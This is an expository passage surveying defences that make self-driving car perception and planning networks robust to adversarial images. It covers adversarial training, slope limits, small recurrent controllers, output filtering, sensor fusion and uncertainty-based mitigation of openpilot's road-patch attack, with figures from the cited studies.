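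The team trained a second network, which steered from laser scans, to obey the rule that it must never drive forward with an obstacle within 20 centimetres. They used interval bounds to guarantee that it did. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, but a specially designed scan could make it drive toward a large object 10 centimetres away. Networks trained on three increasingly strict versions of the rule were immune to such scans, but completed five, four and none of the scenarios respectively. Because interval bounds are loose, some of these failures may come from the method of proof rather than the rule.

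Lechner and colleagues also prove that such training leaves average errors at least as large outside the protected situations as inside them. They assume that the training error stays above the limit enforced inside those situations, which is close to assuming the conclusion, so the robot tests are better evidence.

### Whether larger networks remove the cost

The theorems about network size suggest that the networks in these tests were too small. If so, larger ones should lose less accuracy. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested this with networks that predict the curvature of the road from a camera image. They trained the networks on summer and winter driving, against changes of zero to eight grey levels, and ran 400 closed-loop simulations for each combination of network and training strength. Half of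 the runs took place in autumn or at night, which the training data did not include.

Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road, but none of the networks trained against the larger changes drove safely. Under heavy adversarial training, a convolutional network with 7.7 million weights and a vision transformer with 2 million did better than the basic network with 440,000, as the theorems predict. Ordinary training still gave the best driving overall. Adversarial training made every network drive worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially autumn. The team counted crashes without an attacker present, so these runs measure how much adversarial training harms driving but not how much it protects against attacks.

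The same study found a more hopeful result for gesture recognition.

| Network and training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million weights), ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, adversarial | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| Large vision transformer (304 million), ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, adversarial | 88.9% | 89.7% |

In both adversarial rows, training changed the images by up to eight grey levels and also perturbed the model's weights. The large transformer lost no accuracy, but a smaller transformer with ordinary training scored highest on new images, at 94.1%.

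A smooth fit to this training set (about 1,826 images of 196,608 values each) needs about 359 million weights under Bubeck and Sellke's law. The large transformer has close to that many, but this is probably a coincidence, since the law leaves out constants and the network had already trained on other images. Size helped the laser-scan network much less, and 16 times as many weights added only a few points to its accuracy under the safety rule.

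### Adversarial training of planning networks

Zhang and colleagues did adversarial training with the noise they inject into UniAD and VAD, adjusting the weight of each module's error so that no single module dominated. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds in offline tests.

| Images | UniAD, ordinary | UniAD, adversarial | VAD, ordinary | VAD, adversarial |
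|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Multi-step attack, limited per pixel | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

The training reduced UniAD's average error by 0.77 metres under AutoAttack but increased it by 0.20 metres on unaltered images. If average error were all that mattered, the training would be worthwhile once about 21% of the images were under attack. For VAD, whose error fell by 0.11 metres under attack and rose by 0.35 metres on unaltered images, the figure is 76%. Zhang and colleagues claim a 0.58-metre improvement for VAD in their text, but their table does not show an improvement of that size.

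Oddly, after adversarial training, VAD's error was lower under the multi-step attack than on unaltered images, so that attack was evidently far from the worst case for the planned path. The trained model was also reportedly more resilient in closed-loop CARLA tests, including under ordinary corruption.

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same objective to traffic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a driving policy that maximises its reward in the environment that makes that reward lowest, with other road users as the adversary. Such training can produce crashes no driver could avoid, which teach the policy little. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) therefore generates only scenarios that have a solution and selects among them as training proceeds. In closed-loop tests, the resulting policy's crash rate was 26% lower than with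 plain adversarial training, and it reached the same performance thresholds in 59% of the training steps.

These gains are in how well a car responds to traffic, so a policy can achieve them and still be just as sensitive to a faint pattern in the camera image.

### Limiting the slope by design

A more direct remedy sets a maximum slope before training starts. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, train a controller π to imitate an expert by solving

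minimise the average of L(π(x), u) subject to Lip(π) ≤ α

where x is the vehicle's state, u is the expert's command and α is the chosen limit. If the measured state is wrong by at most ζ, the command is wrong by at most αζ.

A low limit reduces the effect of measurement errors but also weakens the correction that keeps a car in its lane. In the earlier example, a controller that steers back by 2 degrees for every metre of offset holds the car 0.42 metres from the centre despite a steady steering error of 0.84 degrees. If α limits the correction to 1 degree per metre, the car settles 0.84 metres from the centre, beyond the lane's 0.668 metres of room. Al Makdah and colleagues found a similar trade-off in numerical tests on a standard linear problem and a simulated wheeled robot, where greater robustness always meant worse performance under normal conditions.

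Their controllers read the state directly. With a camera, the same limit on how much the steering can change per unit of image change applies to both obstacles and attacks. Suppose an obstacle five pixels square in DAVE-2's input image changes each of its 75 colour values by half the full range and requires a 5-degree steering response. The image has changed by 4.33 units (the square root of the summed squares), so the limit must be at least 1.15 degrees per unit. A change of one grey level in all 39,600 values measures 0.78 units, which under that limit could move the steering by 0.9 degrees. The network might respond far less to such a change, but the limit would not prevent an error large enough to take the car out of its lane.

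Enforcing the limit brings a further loss because it can flatten the network more than necessary. Engineers can keep a deep network's slope below α by restricting the product of its layers' norms, but that product can be much larger than the true slope. In the two-unit fog network, the product was 6.3 and the true slope was only 2. Shrinking the weights until the product reached 2 would cut the true slope to 0.63.

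### Small controllers with memory

Lechner's group had earlier tried making the controller itself very small. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020) describes a 19-unit recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame and steers using features that convolutional layers extract from the camera image. The team reported that this controller coped better than much larger networks when they added random noise to the images.

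That result does not necessarily contradict the theorems about size, because Bubeck and Sellke's limit applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training answers, and a controller this small may be unable to do so. A controller of 19 units is also far easier to analyse with the stability methods of Yin and colleagues. But convolutional layers still process the pixels before the controller does, and an attack can work through them. Random noise is also a mild test, as the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits showed.

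### Filtering over time

Software outside the network can smooth its output. Averaging the last seven estimates reduces independent errors by a factor of about 2.6 (√7). It does not remove a steady bias, such as one caused by a patch on the road. Averaging also adds a delay. At 20 frames a second, the delay averages 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 3 metres.

The delay can cause the second kind of instability. Take the small loop again, with correction fraction k and slope error s. If the controller averages the last m estimates, the car returns to its path only if k(1+s) is positive and below

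2m sin²(π/2m)

Without averaging, m is 1 and the limit is 2. Raising m to 7 lowers the limit to about 0.69, so for k at 0.5 the largest tolerable slope error drops from 3 to about 0.39. Filtering helps when the network's output jitters around the right answer, but it can destabilise the car when the network exaggerates the offset.

### A second kind of sensor

Transfuser and Interfuser use LiDAR as well as cameras, but both still crashed when the cameras were blurred and the LiDAR was working. A detector such as AD² could in principle signal when the software should rely less on the cameras.

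The Munich road tests also suggest that camera and LiDAR failures may coincide more often than expected. Simulated sun glare stopped the camera system at the three highest of five severities, and simulated strong sunlight made the LiDAR system collide at the two highest of three severities. The LiDAR system also failed in simulated fog at every severity. The two systems were tested separately, with few drives each, and nobody has driven that car with both combined.

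### Planning with the network's uncertainty

A planner can also respond to how sure the network is. In 2021, Jiao, Liang and colleagues, in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, modified openpilot to resist the dirty-road patch. They had noticed that the network's confidence in the lane lines fell sharply as the car approached the patch. When confidence drops below a threshold, their version does the following:

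1. It takes the most confident perception output from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds.
2. It runs a second network 20 times with different units switched off, and combines the spread of the answers with the network's own estimate of noise in the data. This gives a standard deviation σ for each point on the lane lines.
3. It moves each lane line inward by σ and plans a path between them, giving more weight to the line with the smaller total uncertainty.
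4. It blends this path with openpilot's usual one and brakes.

The blend uses a combined confidence c = l + r − lr, where l and r are the confidences in the left and right lines. The usual path gets weight c and the cautious one gets 1 − c. If both confidences are 0.3, c is 0.51 and the two paths get about equal weight.

In closed-loop simulation at 20 metres per second, the patch pushed the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways with the original system and 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the modified one. Across 12 combinations of patch position and pattern, the reduction ranged from 55% to 91%. Braking cannot explain all of the reduction, because it was still about 67% in a test that used recorded highway images and simulated vehicle motion at a fixed speed. Without the patch, both systems kept to the lane centre. The team did not test a real car.

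Like the runtime correction of Miao and colleagues, this method leaves the perception network as sensitive as before and helps by changing how the rest of the car handles the network's errors. It depends on confidence falling when perception goes wrong. The attack used in the tests was designed against the original openpilot, so the method remains untested against a patch designed to move the lane lines while keeping confidence high.

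Jiao and colleagues also do not report how often worn markings or bad weather would trigger the brakes unnecessarily. Braking whenever the network's predictions are uncertain may make a car safer in its lane but still leave it at risk of being hit from behind.
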